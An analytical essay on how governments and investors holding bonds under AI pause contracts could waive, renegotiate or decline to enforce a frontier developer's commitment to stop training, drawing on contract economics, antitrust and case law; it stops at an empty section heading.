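# Renegotiation and waiver of AI pause contracts by governments and investors

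## What a pause contract is and who can lift it

A pause contract is an enforceable agreement in which an AI developer promises to stop specified work when a stated danger sign (the trigger) appears, and to forfeit money or other assets (the bond) if it doesn't stop. "Bond" here never means a tradable debt security. The holder is the party entitled to claim the bond, most plausibly a government or an investor. The relevant developers are the few companies training the most capable, or "frontier", models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

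People have discussed pausing AI for years, mostly focusing on what should trigger a pause and how to verify that work has stopped. A contract backed by a bond adds another difficulty because the holder can ordinarily give up its claim to the bond. If the holder comes to want the work resumed as much as the developer does, the two can agree to lift the pause, regardless of the effect on everyone else. Nobody appears to have signed such a contract yet, so claims about how one would work are inferred from contract theory, law and the record of comparable agreements.

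### From signing to resumption

In an invented example, a developer and a government sign a pause contract in January, and the developer puts up a $2 billion bond. The contract names a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, and an outside laboratory that will run them on each new model. In June a model fails, and the laboratory certifies the failure. The developer must then stop training until the model, with new safeguards, passes a stricter set of tests, or until a fixed date if the parties chose one. The developer gets its bond back at the end if it waits, but forfeits it to the government if it keeps training.

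Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's list of what a credible pause must specify, which is "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". *AI breakout time*, a forum post proposing an enforceable pause, lists the usual options for the trigger. The pause could freeze every company at its present level, or let the laggards catch up with the leader and go no further. It could also forbid progress beyond a defined dangerous capability, cap the chips that any one entity may hold, or cap the computing power used in a single training run. A test for dangerous capability requires judgement, whereas a cap on chips mostly requires counting. The parties may therefore revisit the result of a capability test once the pause starts to harm their interests.

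Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the scheme that Felstead considers the most developed, which relies on capability tests. A developer whose model fails would stop training and fine-tuning that model and similar ones, stop deploying them, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and hold back related research from publication. Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar a model must be to count. They suggest that the safety threshold for resuming might be higher than the danger threshold that started the pause, and they expect whoever decides to need discretion.

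A release condition is a circumstance, written into the contract in advance, in which the pause ends without forfeit. A pause that ends this way has served its purpose. But whoever has discretion to decide whether the condition has been met can also end the pause early. Alaga and Schuett give that power to a different party in each of their four versions.

| Version | What holds the developer to the pause | Who decides that work may resume |
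|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | Contractual penalties, with the other developers watching | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests several developers' models | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | A regulator with power to fine | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The pausing agreement, which developers sign with one another, comes closest to a pause contract. A third party runs the tests, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. In a variant, each developer signs separately with a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In the main version, the developers decide when to resume, even though they lose money by waiting. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign such an agreement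 and preferred to rely on an auditor or a law.

### Four ways a pause can fail

In the invented June case, where training has stopped and $2 billion is at stake, the developer might simply break the pause and pay. Alaga and Schuett anticipated this problem. They note that in many jurisdictions it is hard to force a party to do what it promised, so a developer can treat the penalty as a price, though they expect severe damage to its reputation. The obvious remedy is a larger bond.

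The government might instead write to the developer and give up its claim. This waiver is the claim holder's own decision, and it can cover the whole pause or a single training run.

The two parties could also agree to change the contract, which is called a modification. They could raise the test threshold, bring the end date forward, or agree that the next model is not "similar" to the one that failed. The developer then complies fully with a contract that no longer requires much of it.

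The government might also do nothing, even after the developer trains in breach of the contract and the laboratory reports it. Such non-enforcement may leave no document, and for a long time outsiders may be unable to tell whether the government has decided not to bring a claim or is still preparing one.

A release is any act by which the holder gives up its claim, including waiver, modification and non-enforcement. The developer then resumes work and keeps its bond, so release should be treated separately from breach, in which the developer breaks its promise and pays. Release is tempting because of the joint gain, which is what the developer and holder together gain if work resumes, leaving out the effects on everyone else. A contract is renegotiation-proof if changing it will never be in its parties' joint interest.

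Attempts to keep the parties from lifting a pause by themselves tend to involve an outsider. A third-party beneficiary is an outsider to whom the contract gives an enforceable right. An escrow places the assets with a neutral agent, who releases them only on stated conditions. Either arrangement could still leave room for an indemnity, which is a promise by someone to cover the developer's losses. The developer would then forfeit the bond but get the money back from whoever made the promise.

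### What exists at the end of 2026

A short search (one of the web and two of the news, covering October to early December 2026) found no signed pause contract with a bond, though a confidential one could still exist. Legal guidance from the time also suggests that none had been signed. *AI Pacing Agreements*, published by the law firm Holland & Knight in autumn 2026, addresses companies that are considering joint commitments to slow down. In November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were still advising on how to make such pacts safely, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

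Antitrust law is one reason for the gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead explains, courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its justification. A pause contract between competitors looks much like such an agreement. Worse, the features that would make it work, such as verification and consequences for defection, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

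The antitrust objection should carry less weight when a developer signs alone with a government or an investor, because the other party is not a competitor. This is an inference, and no court has ruled on such a contract. A rival company would willingly enforce the pause, since it gains from every month the developer loses. But antitrust law makes a contract with a rival risky, which leaves enforcement to governments and investors, who may have their own reasons to waive the pause.

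Companies instead offer pledges, which each company can rewrite on its own, as Anthropic did with its own policy in 2026. In one such pledge, on 30 November that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning a closer match between its behaviour and human intentions.

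Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model has several parts of a pause contract (a kind of work that stops, a date, and a rough test for resuming), but it has no holder. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. In the reading of the Spanish-language Diario TI article *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

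UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller internal research continues in the meantime. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a point in its cycle when it would have been doing other work anyway. Without an agreed definition of what must stop and someone entitled to check, people outside the company have little basis for judging whether it has really paused.

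In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that carried the announcement, Amodei does not claim that pledges are enough; he calls for legislation and hopes to formalise Anthropic's own steps over time. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have already fallen short of an earlier pledge by giving outside evaluators less than the employee-level access they promised.

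Political agreements add little force. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator finds that nothing legally compels the six companies that signed the September 2026 White House accord to follow it. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay, but UA.News notes that they named no consequences for a company that breaks the rules.

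Two instruments resemble pause contracts but do not oblige a developer to pause. OpenAI's signed contract with the US Department of War restricts how the department may use its models, but does not govern training. OpenAI believes the contract locks in the present law on autonomous weapons, which Howard and Versweyveld (2026) dispute in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. The prediction market Kalshi has drawn up terms for a contract that pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development for safety reasons before a set date. The money passes between traders, and the developers have no obligations under the contract.

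### Why a holder may want the work resumed

A government that holds the bond has to consider its rivals as well as its citizens' safety. Race pressure is the growing disadvantage of staying paused while rivals continue, or while one believes they do. Amodei expresses the standard worry when he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He describes even six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

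It is debatable how justified this worry is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not closely follow American ones by learning from their models and methods. On that view, if the United States slowed down by limiting computing power, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If this is right, a government would have less reason to grant a release than it might think, but it would still act on what it believed.

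A government that orders a halt can also lift it, on terms it settles with the company concerned. In June 2026 the US government placed controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Almost 20 days later, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls in return for commitments on security risks and future releases. The episode doesn't prove that a government would abandon a well-founded pause, since there was no contract or bond, and the danger was in dispute after Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do the same thing.

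Investors have a simpler motive, at least in theory, because a paused model earns nothing. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion, and within two weeks Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the company as trying to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations.

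Yet the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's rise is weak evidence, and UA.News points out that a brokerage began recommending the stock that day and that the company joined an MSCI share index. Still, investors might not mind a pause. UA.News cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last and a company that spends less on the race has a clearer path to profit. Bondholders might therefore want work resumed less often than one would assume. Pressure to resume would probably come if the pause were long. The same article reports a warning that a delay past January could have effects in the second half of 2027.

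### Other ways for a company to bind itself

A contract with an outside holder is only one way for an AI company to bind itself. An informal 2026 comment on a discussion forum considered several others and concluded that a company could "probably not" legally commit itself never to take the lead, on pain of self-destruction. The comment cites no cases and is not legal authority, but it is useful for showing how the same problem recurs in different legal forms.

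A company could write the commitment into its charter, but its board can vote to change the charter. The commenter expects that a judge would allow the change, even against the charter's own words, if the shareholders agreed. The company could also place itself under a non-profit charged with enforcing the commitment, but the non-profit's board can decide not to enforce it. Or it could promise value to its creditors if it races, but it can later restructure the debt with them. In pause contract terms, the non-profit's decision is non-enforcement and the creditors' is modification. The charter is the weakest of the three because the company can change it without persuading an outside holder of the commitment.

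A company might instead arrange for its chips or model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) to be destroyed if it broke its commitment. The commenter expects the government to step in, especially if the destruction would leave creditors unpaid, and thinks a judge would disapprove of a company that deliberately wiped out its own shareholders. The penalty would then fail because an outside authority blocked it, not because those with the power to enforce it changed their minds.

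In the design that the commenter thinks might survive in court, the company issues restricted shares, perhaps 90% of the company, to a trusted outsider. The shares carry no votes, and later share issues cannot dilute them. If the company races, they become ordinary shares and the outsider takes control. A judge would probably let the conversion stand because the outsider has owned the shares all along.

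Owning the shares gives the outsider a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to conclude that racing would be fine this time, and the outsider can strike a deal with the board before the trigger is reached. The trigger must also be unambiguous and never go off by mistake, which the commenter considers hard enough by itself. The commenter also suspects that anyone trustworthy enough to hold such shares would not want them.

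## Why a larger bond does not stop a release both parties want

Suppose the government and the developer in the June case had agreed on a bond of $20 billion instead of $2 billion. Breaking the pause would then cost the developer far more than it could earn by training. But the government could still release the developer, and the extra $18 billion would not make a release less attractive to either of them.

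### The arithmetic of a release

Let *g* be the developer's gain if work resumes, *w* the holder's gain (negative if the holder prefers the pause), *h* the harm to everyone else, and *B* the bond. A developer that breaches gains *g* and pays *B*, so it comes out ahead only if *g* exceeds *B*.

In a release, nobody pays the bond. The developer may pay the holder some sum *t* for its consent, which leaves the developer with *g* − *t* and the holder with *w* + *t*. Add the two together and the payment cancels out, leaving the joint gain, *g* + *w*. Some price will therefore suit both parties whenever

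*g* + *w* > 0

The bond is missing from this condition because anything the developer forfeited would go to the holder. The threat of forfeiture may help the holder negotiate a better price, but it can't change the total the two have to share. The harm is missing because the people who suffer it have no part in the deal.

In a hypothetical example, the bond is $20 billion. Resuming would gain the developer $8 billion and do $50 billion of harm to others. The government would also gain $1 billion, perhaps because a rival state is catching up. The table gives each side's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with a pause that holds.

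| Outcome | Developer | Holder | The pair together | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause holds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer breaches and forfeits the bond | −12 | +21 | +9 | −50 |
| The holder releases the developer for $3.5 billion | +4.5 | +4.5 | +9 | −50 |

The developer won't breach, because a breach would leave it $12 billion worse off. But it will pay the holder $3.5 billion for a release, which splits their joint gain of $9 billion equally. The release leaves the world as a whole $41 billion worse off. Raising the bond to $200 billion would change only what the developer and the holder gain or lose from a breach, so both would still want the release.

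The holder may agree to a release even if it does not want the work to resume. If resuming would cost the government $3 billion (*w* = −$3 billion), the joint gain is still $5 billion. The developer can pay $5.5 billion, which leaves each side $2.5 billion ahead. The holder refuses every price the developer would pay only when *w* is below −$8 billion.

A government might eliminate the joint gain from a release by counting some of the public harm as its own loss. In the first version of the example, it would have to count 18% of the $50 billion, or $9 billion. Whether the pause survives therefore depends on how much of the harm the holder counts as its own, and hardly at all on the size of the bond. The bond must exceed *g*, since otherwise the developer can resume without asking anyone. Above that level, the bond gives the holder the power to refuse, and increasing it further adds nothing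 if the holder would rather sell its consent.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, find that damages can cancel out in the same way in ordinary commerce. They consider a seller whose costs have risen and who threatens to walk away unless the buyer pays more. A mutually acceptable new price exists if the value created by performance exceeds the difference between the damages the buyer would receive and the damages the seller would pay. When those two sums are equal, the difference is zero, so the level of damages does not affect whether such a price exists. The same arithmetic applies to a release, even though a release cancels a promised performance and their bargain preserves one.

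### What could stop the bargain

The result assumes that the parties can bargain cheaply, that both know what is at stake, and that the developer can pay. Bargaining costs reduce the joint gain, so a release happens only if *g* + *w* exceeds them. One ministry and one company could surely settle a $9 billion deal for a tiny fraction of that. The costs would be higher if a hundred investors each held part of the claim and all had to agree.

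Private information can be a bigger obstacle to agreeing a release. Suppose that resuming would cost the holder $3 billion, and it thinks the developer is equally likely to gain $4 billion or $8 billion. If the holder can make only one offer, it does best to demand just under $8 billion, because an even chance of netting about $5 billion is worth more than the certain $1 billion or so it would net by demanding just under $4 billion. A developer that would gain only $4 billion then refuses, and the pause continues even though a release would have left the pair $1 billion better off. This protection is fragile, since another round of talks could end it. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, propose deliberately creating private information to make renegotiation too costly to attempt.

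The developer's ability to pay matters only if the holder is reluctant, because a holder that wants the work resumed may grant a release for nothing. Even a reluctant holder can be paid out of a bond deposited in advance. For example, the government could keep $5.5 billion of a $20 billion deposit and return $14.5 billion. A larger deposit could therefore make a release easier to afford. A government might also prefer concessions to cash, as when the Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models in return for security commitments.

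People may also be less calculating than standard theory assumes. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran a laboratory experiment in which 490 participants could make investments that benefited their trading partners. Standard theory predicts that a contract will not encourage such investments if the partners can renegotiate it. Yet option contracts, which give one side the right to trade on terms set in advance, significantly improved the incentive to invest. Perhaps people feel some loyalty to the terms they first agreed. It would be rash to rely on that loyalty in a pause contract, where billions of dollars and a rival's progress may weigh against it.

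### Why a good contract stops suiting its makers

Both parties presumably signed in January because they thought the pause worthwhile. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, explain how a contract that is the best available at signing can stop being the best later, either because the parties learn something new or because one of them does something irreversible.

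Their example of an irreversible act is studying for a school test. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier if she cancelled. But pupils who expect her to cancel have little reason to study.

New information has a similar effect in their model of insurance. A firm insures itself against low profitability. The insurer can't observe profitability, but it can see how many people the firm employs. The contract therefore makes a firm that claims to be doing badly employ fewer people than it should, so that a healthy firm would lose too much by making the same claim. After the first round of cuts, the insurer knows the firm really is in trouble, and both would gain from letting it hire again. But if a healthy firm expects this leniency, it has more reason to make a false claim.

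A renegotiation-proof contract is one that its parties never jointly want to change. Attar and colleagues credit Dewatripont with first pointing out the problem such contracts avoid, in 1989 work on labour contracts. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole had examined renegotiation in the sale and rental of durable goods a year earlier. Dewatripont and Maskin draw the general lesson from this research that if the parties can write a complete contract, the freedom to renegotiate can only hurt them, because they could have included any helpful change at the start.

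A pause contract has both weaknesses. The threat of a pause gives the developer a reason to spend money on safeguards before the June tests, but once the model has failed, no spending can change the result. A rival state may also release a stronger model in the meantime, so a government that would have lost $10 billion from a release in January may gain $1 billion from one in June.

The prospect of a release also weakens the contract from the start. If the pause were certain to hold, failing the tests would cost the developer its whole $8 billion gain, so it would spend up to that much to be sure of passing. If it expects to buy a release for $3.5 billion, it will spend at most that much. If it expects a free waiver, the contract gives it no reason to spend anything on passing.

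The school test is an imperfect comparison, though. Cancelling the test harms nobody, because its only purpose was to make the pupils study. A pause also has to prevent the harm that further training might do, and that danger remains after the model has failed.

Dewatripont and Maskin describe a closer parallel for investors. An entrepreneur brings a lender a bad project that needs one dollar in each of two periods. The project returns nothing after the first period and between one and two dollars after the second, so it loses money overall. But once the lender has spent the first dollar, the second brings back more than it costs. The lender would like to commit to never refinancing bad projects, so that nobody brings it one, but it will refinance this one if it has the funds. An investor holding the bond of a developer with a half-trained model could face a similar temptation.

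Economists often deal with the problem by considering only renegotiation-proof contracts, and accepting that these may be worse than a contract the parties could not change. This is little help to the public. If a government expects *w* to be −$10 billion for three months and +$1 billion afterwards, a renegotiation-proof pause lasts three months. The parties will never want to change it, because it ends when they would have ended it anyway. It ends then even if the danger to everyone else is as great as before.

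### Promising not to change the contract

The parties could instead write a longer pause and promise never to modify it. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, don't hold parties to such a promise. In Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co. (1919), an employer had orally consented to an employee's investment, although their contract ruled out oral waivers and amendments. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held that this clause did not invalidate the consent, because "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." According to a comment on section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, parties likewise "cannot by agreement preclude themselves from varying their duties to each other".

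Courts have rarely had to apply this rule, which comes from disputes about oral changes, to an outright ban on renegotiation. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, found no reported English or American case in which anyone had asked a court to enforce such a ban in a two-party contract. Still, Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, report that courts will not enforce one. The courts reason that parties renegotiate to get a deal that better suits the new circumstances, so the party entitled to performance ends up no worse off. This reasoning leaves out the effects on anyone outside the contract.

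Courts are more willing to enforce a clause that requires changes to be in writing. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, permits such clauses. In other contracts, American courts have often disregarded them when a party had relied on an oral change. The UK Supreme Court upheld one in Rock Advertising v MWB (2018). Such a clause might stop a developer from claiming that an official waived the pause over the phone. But it could not make the government sue, and it would not stop a government and a developer who both want a release, because they can sign a written one.

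Moving the contract to another jurisdiction probably wouldn't help, because Davis knew of none that enforced bans on modification. The parties could instruct an arbitrator to ignore any later change, but they could then agree to remove the arbitrator's authority.

If courts did enforce bans, the size of the bond would matter again. The release would be void, so a government that had accepted $3.5 billion for it could still sue for the $20 billion. A developer that foresaw this would be foolish to rely on the release. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar find a similar effect in their model, where a seller that expects the court to strike down a modification breaches instead of seeking one. The developer in the example would lose by breaching, so it would stay paused.

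Davis points out that a ban on changing the contract works only if a party can and will prove the change in court, and that parties can disguise a change as a separate transaction. For example, a government that wanted the work to resume could overpay the developer for some other service by the amount of the bond. It might also become known for never collecting bonds.

The court would also have to enforce the bond, and American courts refuse to enforce what they consider a penalty, meaning a sum larger than the other side would have gained from performance. In Lake River v. Carborundum (1985), which Schwartz and Sepe criticise, a customer had promised to send at least 22,500 tons of a mineral for bagging and sent only 12,000. The bagging company claimed the full price of the missing tonnage, $241,000, and lost, because the payment would have left it better off than if the customer had kept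 its promise.

A developer could make the same argument about a $20 billion bond if the breach cost the government only $3 billion, or nothing. If the court cut the award to $3 billion, the developer would gain $5 billion by breaking the pause. It is unclear how a court would treat a contract meant to protect the public, but a very large bond might fail to deter even an ordinary breach.

### Whether courts should enforce a ban

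Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that courts should let parties, or at least sophisticated ones, write contracts that they cannot modify. She regards a contract as a way for two parties to bind themselves jointly, as well as to bind each to the other. Davis explains her argument through cases where a worker's effort comes well before its results, as with managers' pay. A company promises a manager a bonus that depends on results. Once the manager has done the work, both may prefer to replace the uncertain bonus with a fixed sum, because the manager is more averse to risk than the company. But a manager who expects the replacement has no reason to work hard for the bonus.

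Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, want courts to enforce bans on renegotiation because the bans can encourage investment. Davis illustrates this type of argument with a software developer building a website for a retailer. The developer will do extra work on the site's look and feel if the contract lets it name a final price, which the retailer must take or leave. If the retailer can reject the price and then haggle, the developer may not recover the cost of the extra work, so it won't do that work. Schwartz and Scott think refusing to enforce a ban defeats one of the basic reasons for having contract law.

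Schwartz and Sepe also argue that the law is unfair to weaker parties. Courts let parties choose what to trade but restrict their choice of remedies and their control over later changes to the contract. Large companies can often get round these restrictions by rewriting the terms of the trade, but weaker parties lack the means and knowledge to do so.

Davis doubts that many parties want contracts they cannot change. A ban on modification reduces their flexibility, and asking for one may reveal a weak bargaining position. Courts already refuse to enforce some modifications that one side extracted by threats. He also argues that parties could get much the same effect by promising the benefits of any modification to a trust with many beneficiaries, but he finds no sign that they do so. His argument is reasonable for ordinary commerce, where the parties bear any harm that comes from being able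 to renegotiate. In a pause contract, much of that harm falls on the public, so a lack of interest among developers and holders is weak evidence of whether a ban would be worthwhile.

Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, shows that enforcing a ban on renegotiation can reduce the total gain even when both parties are rational and well informed. In his model, an employer wants a worker who has no wealth to try hard at two tasks in succession. In his numerical example, each success is worth 6 to the employer, and trying hard costs the worker 1 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays for success.

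With an enforceable ban on renegotiation, the employer does best by threatening to offer no bonus for the second task if the first one fails. This threat gives the worker more reason to succeed at the first task, so the employer can offer a smaller bonus for it. After a failure, both sides would gain from restoring the second bonus, but the ban prevents this. Without the ban, the threat is not credible, and the employer pays for hard work on both tasks. With these figures, the ban raises the employer's expected profit from 5.6 to 6.32 but cuts the worker's gain from 2 to 1, so their total falls from 7.6 to 7.32.

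Schmitz also gives a case in which the ban helps. If the employer has an alternative project worth 6, it will hire the worker only if courts enforce the ban, which raises the total from 6 to 7.32. He concludes that the right rule depends on the situation. His objection to bans relies on the worker's lack of wealth, since parties who could pay each other freely would choose whatever contract gave the largest total. The objection therefore applies less to a developer that can deposit $20 billion.

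Most of this dispute concerns what is good for the parties. Schwartz and Scott limit their case for following companies' preferences to contracts that don't affect outsiders, but a pause contract exists because of its effects on outsiders. The public might therefore have reason to want an enforceable ban even when neither party does. But bans can hurt outsiders too. Davis gives the example of a supplier whose customers agree to pay heavy penalties if they switch to a new competitor. The competitor stands a better chance if the supplier and its customers can waive the penalties. A court that enforced every ban would protect that supplier along with the pause, so courts would need a way to tell the two kinds of contract apart.

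## Whether a contract that can be changed still influences a rival

A pause contract is partly meant to persuade rival developers and rival states that they can slow down too. A rival that expects the government to release the developer from the contract within weeks has little reason to slow down. Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary markets since the 1980s, asking whether a company can influence a competitor by signing a contract with a third party if the two signers can later change it.

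### A contract meant to keep a competitor out

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The company signs a contract with its workers that requires it to produce more if the competitor enters than it would otherwise choose. High output pushes down the price, which makes entry less profitable. The competitor reads the contract and decides whether to enter. The workers' union can then offer the company a new contract.

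If the company and the union have the same information, the contract does not deter the competitor. Once the competitor has entered, the extra output the contract requires only reduces what the company and its workers have to share, so they agree to produce less. The competitor enters because it expects them to do this.

The contract may still influence the rival if the company has learned something that the union can't see, such as the strength of demand. The union then has the same difficulty as a holder that doesn't know what a release is worth to the developer. The union may do best to ask a price for its consent that the company will pay only when demand is weak.

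When demand is strong, the company refuses and keeps overproducing, even though a cut would have left the two of them better off. Suppose a competitor thinks weak and strong demand are equally likely, and that by entering it would gain $3 million if output fell but lose $5 million if it didn't. It would stay out, because entering would lose it $1 million on average.

The union can't simply offer a lower price when demand is strong, because the company would then claim that demand was strong whenever it was weak. Dewatripont finds that this kind of obstacle can keep output high after entry. Private information can therefore help the parties to a contract by making their threat believable, although it usually makes them worse off.

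A pause contract is meant to encourage restraint in rivals, whereas the company in Dewatripont's model threatens its competitor. But a rival developer would have to make a similar calculation to that competitor's. If the government and the paused developer both know what resuming is worth, the rival should expect the government to release the developer as soon as resuming would produce a joint gain. If only the developer knows, the pause may last longer.

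Verification could weaken the pause in one respect. An inspector who checks that training has stopped may also learn how valuable the half-trained model is. A government with that information could offer to release the developer from the pause at a price the developer would accept.

### Published contracts and secret changes

Dewatripont's competitor knows which contract is in force when it makes its decision, but in *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995), the parties publish a contract and can then replace it in secret. The model has two competing pairs, each with a principal who sets the terms and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. Each agent has private information about itself. The parties can renegotiate both before and after the agents learn this information, and the agents then choose their actions at the same time.

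Caillaud and colleagues find that a published contract can still influence the other pair, depending on whether one agent does more or less when the other does more, and on whether the other agent's activity helps or harms the principal.

A simplified example shows why publication can matter. A manager carries out an activity for an owner. Each unit costs her either $2 million or $4 million, with equal probability. She learns which after signing, and can quit if she would lose money. The first unit is worth about $10 million to the owner, and each further unit is worth $1 million less than the one before.

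The owner can't see the manager's costs, so he has to pay a low-cost manager extra to stop her from pretending that her costs are high. The extra payment is $2 million for every unit he would ask of a high-cost manager. To reduce that payment, he asks a high-cost manager for only four units, although six would be worth their cost. The manager then gains $4 million on average.

If the owner publishes a contract that guarantees the manager an average gain of $6 million, she will refuse any secret replacement that gives her less. Since the owner has to give her the $6 million anyway, he no longer saves anything by asking for too few units when her costs are high, so he asks for six. A rival can predict this without seeing the secret contract.

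Publishing a guarantee below $4 million would have no effect, because the owner would secretly replace it with the four-unit contract, which both parties prefer. In this example, publication can commit the pair to more of the costly activity than they would choose in secret, but never to less. It also can't commit them to more than six units, because beyond that both would gain from cutting back.

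The higher guarantee reduces the owner's average profit from $20 million to $19 million. He will offer it only if the rival's response is worth more than $1 million to him. If the rival tends to copy the activity, the owner gains only if the copying helps him. If the rival tends to back off, the owner gains only if the rival's activity was hurting him.

### Restraint or training as the costly activity

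Caillaud and colleagues were writing about competing companies, so applying this model to a pause is an inference. The result depends on whether the contract pays the developer for restraint or for training. The table assumes the holder gains when rivals hold back and loses when they train.

| What the contract pays for | Rivals respond with more of the same | Rivals respond with less of it |
|---|---|---|
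| Restraint | Publication can support more restraint | Rivals race harder, so publication doesn't help the holder |
| Training | Rivals also train more, so publication doesn't help the holder | Publication can support more training |

If a government compensates a developer for lost revenue and only the developer knows how much each month of waiting costs, restraint is the costly activity. A published guarantee of generous compensation could then make a longer pause believable, provided that rivals respond to restraint by holding back too. A bond that the developer recovers in stages while it stays paused might have a similar effect. But the pause would still end when the developer and the holder both gained from ending it, just as the owner and manager stop at six units.

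If an investor pays for a developer's computing power and only the developer knows how expensive further progress will be, training is the costly activity. Publishing their contract could then commit them to more training, but not to less. A commitment to more training might discourage weaker rivals. If the contract included a pause, however, rivals would have reason to suspect that the parties had secretly dropped it.

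How rivals would respond to restraint is uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies gain several months by following American ones suggests that their progress would slow somewhat, whatever they intended, if the Americans paused. But a rival might also see a pause as its best chance to catch up, and spend more. In that case, publishing the contract would give the holder no advantage to offset the losses from the pause.

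### A holder that cannot see what the rival did

A release may also fail because the holder doesn't know what rivals are doing. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives the example of a bank that can see its borrower expand but can't see the borrower's competitors doing the same. Similarly, a government might know what a domestic company produces but not what a foreign company produces.

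In one model, a rival moves first, and a player who has signed a contract with a partner sees the move and responds. Before responding, she can offer her partner a new contract, secretly and at no cost. If the partner also sees the rival's move, and the contract can refer to it, the contract has no influence on the rival, because the two will renegotiate whenever it would make her act against their joint interest. If the partner can't see the move, the original contract sometimes survives.

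In one of their examples, a bargaining game, the rival can offer the player a small share, worth 1 to her, or a large share, worth 3. She gets nothing if she refuses. Without a contract she would accept even the small share, so the rival offers that. But if she has agreed to pay her partner 1 only if she accepts an offer, accepting the small share gains her nothing, so she is willing to refuse it.

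If the rival makes the small offer anyway, the player and her partner would together gain 1 if she accepted it. She could ask him to reduce his fee, but he can't see the offer, and a player with a large offer would also like to pay less. If he assumes the offer was large, he rejects any fee below 1, and she refuses the small offer. A rival that expects this will make the large offer.

This is only one possible outcome. The rival can't see the contract either, so it may offer the small share, expecting the player to give in. Gerratana and Koçkesen show which outcomes are possible but don't claim that the most favourable one will occur.

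In another of their games, the contract is meant to make the player take the same action whatever the rival does, so her partner expects the same payment in every case. After one of the rival's moves, she would gain 1 by acting differently, so she offers her partner an extra half to agree to a change. He can accept without knowing what the rival did, because he will be better off either way. The contract therefore does not influence the rival.

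An unconditional pause looks more like this second game. Suppose the developer must stay paused whatever its rivals do, and the holder cares only about money. The holder expects to collect nothing because the developer will comply, so it would gain from accepting any payment to release the developer. The holder's ignorance is more likely to protect a pause if the contract has clauses about rivals' conduct, so that the amount the holder expects to receive depends on what rivals have done.

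For example, a developer might ask for a release because a rival had resumed training. An investor that couldn't check this might refuse, while a government with an intelligence service might know it was true and agree. The protection also disappears if the rival's move can later be proved in court, since the contract could then refer to it.

Gerratana and Koçkesen extend the analysis to a company that chooses its output after a market leader does. Under their assumptions, the follower may be able to use a renegotiable contract to get the leader to produce less than it otherwise would, even when the follower's contract partner can't observe the leader at all. But the contract can't bring the leader's output below the level it would choose if both companies moved at once.

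Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) found that a renegotiable contract can sometimes influence a rival if its parties can't freely compensate each other. This might apply to a pause contract when a government is reluctant to change it and can't accept money or concessions in return for its consent.

### Using a coin toss to deter renegotiation

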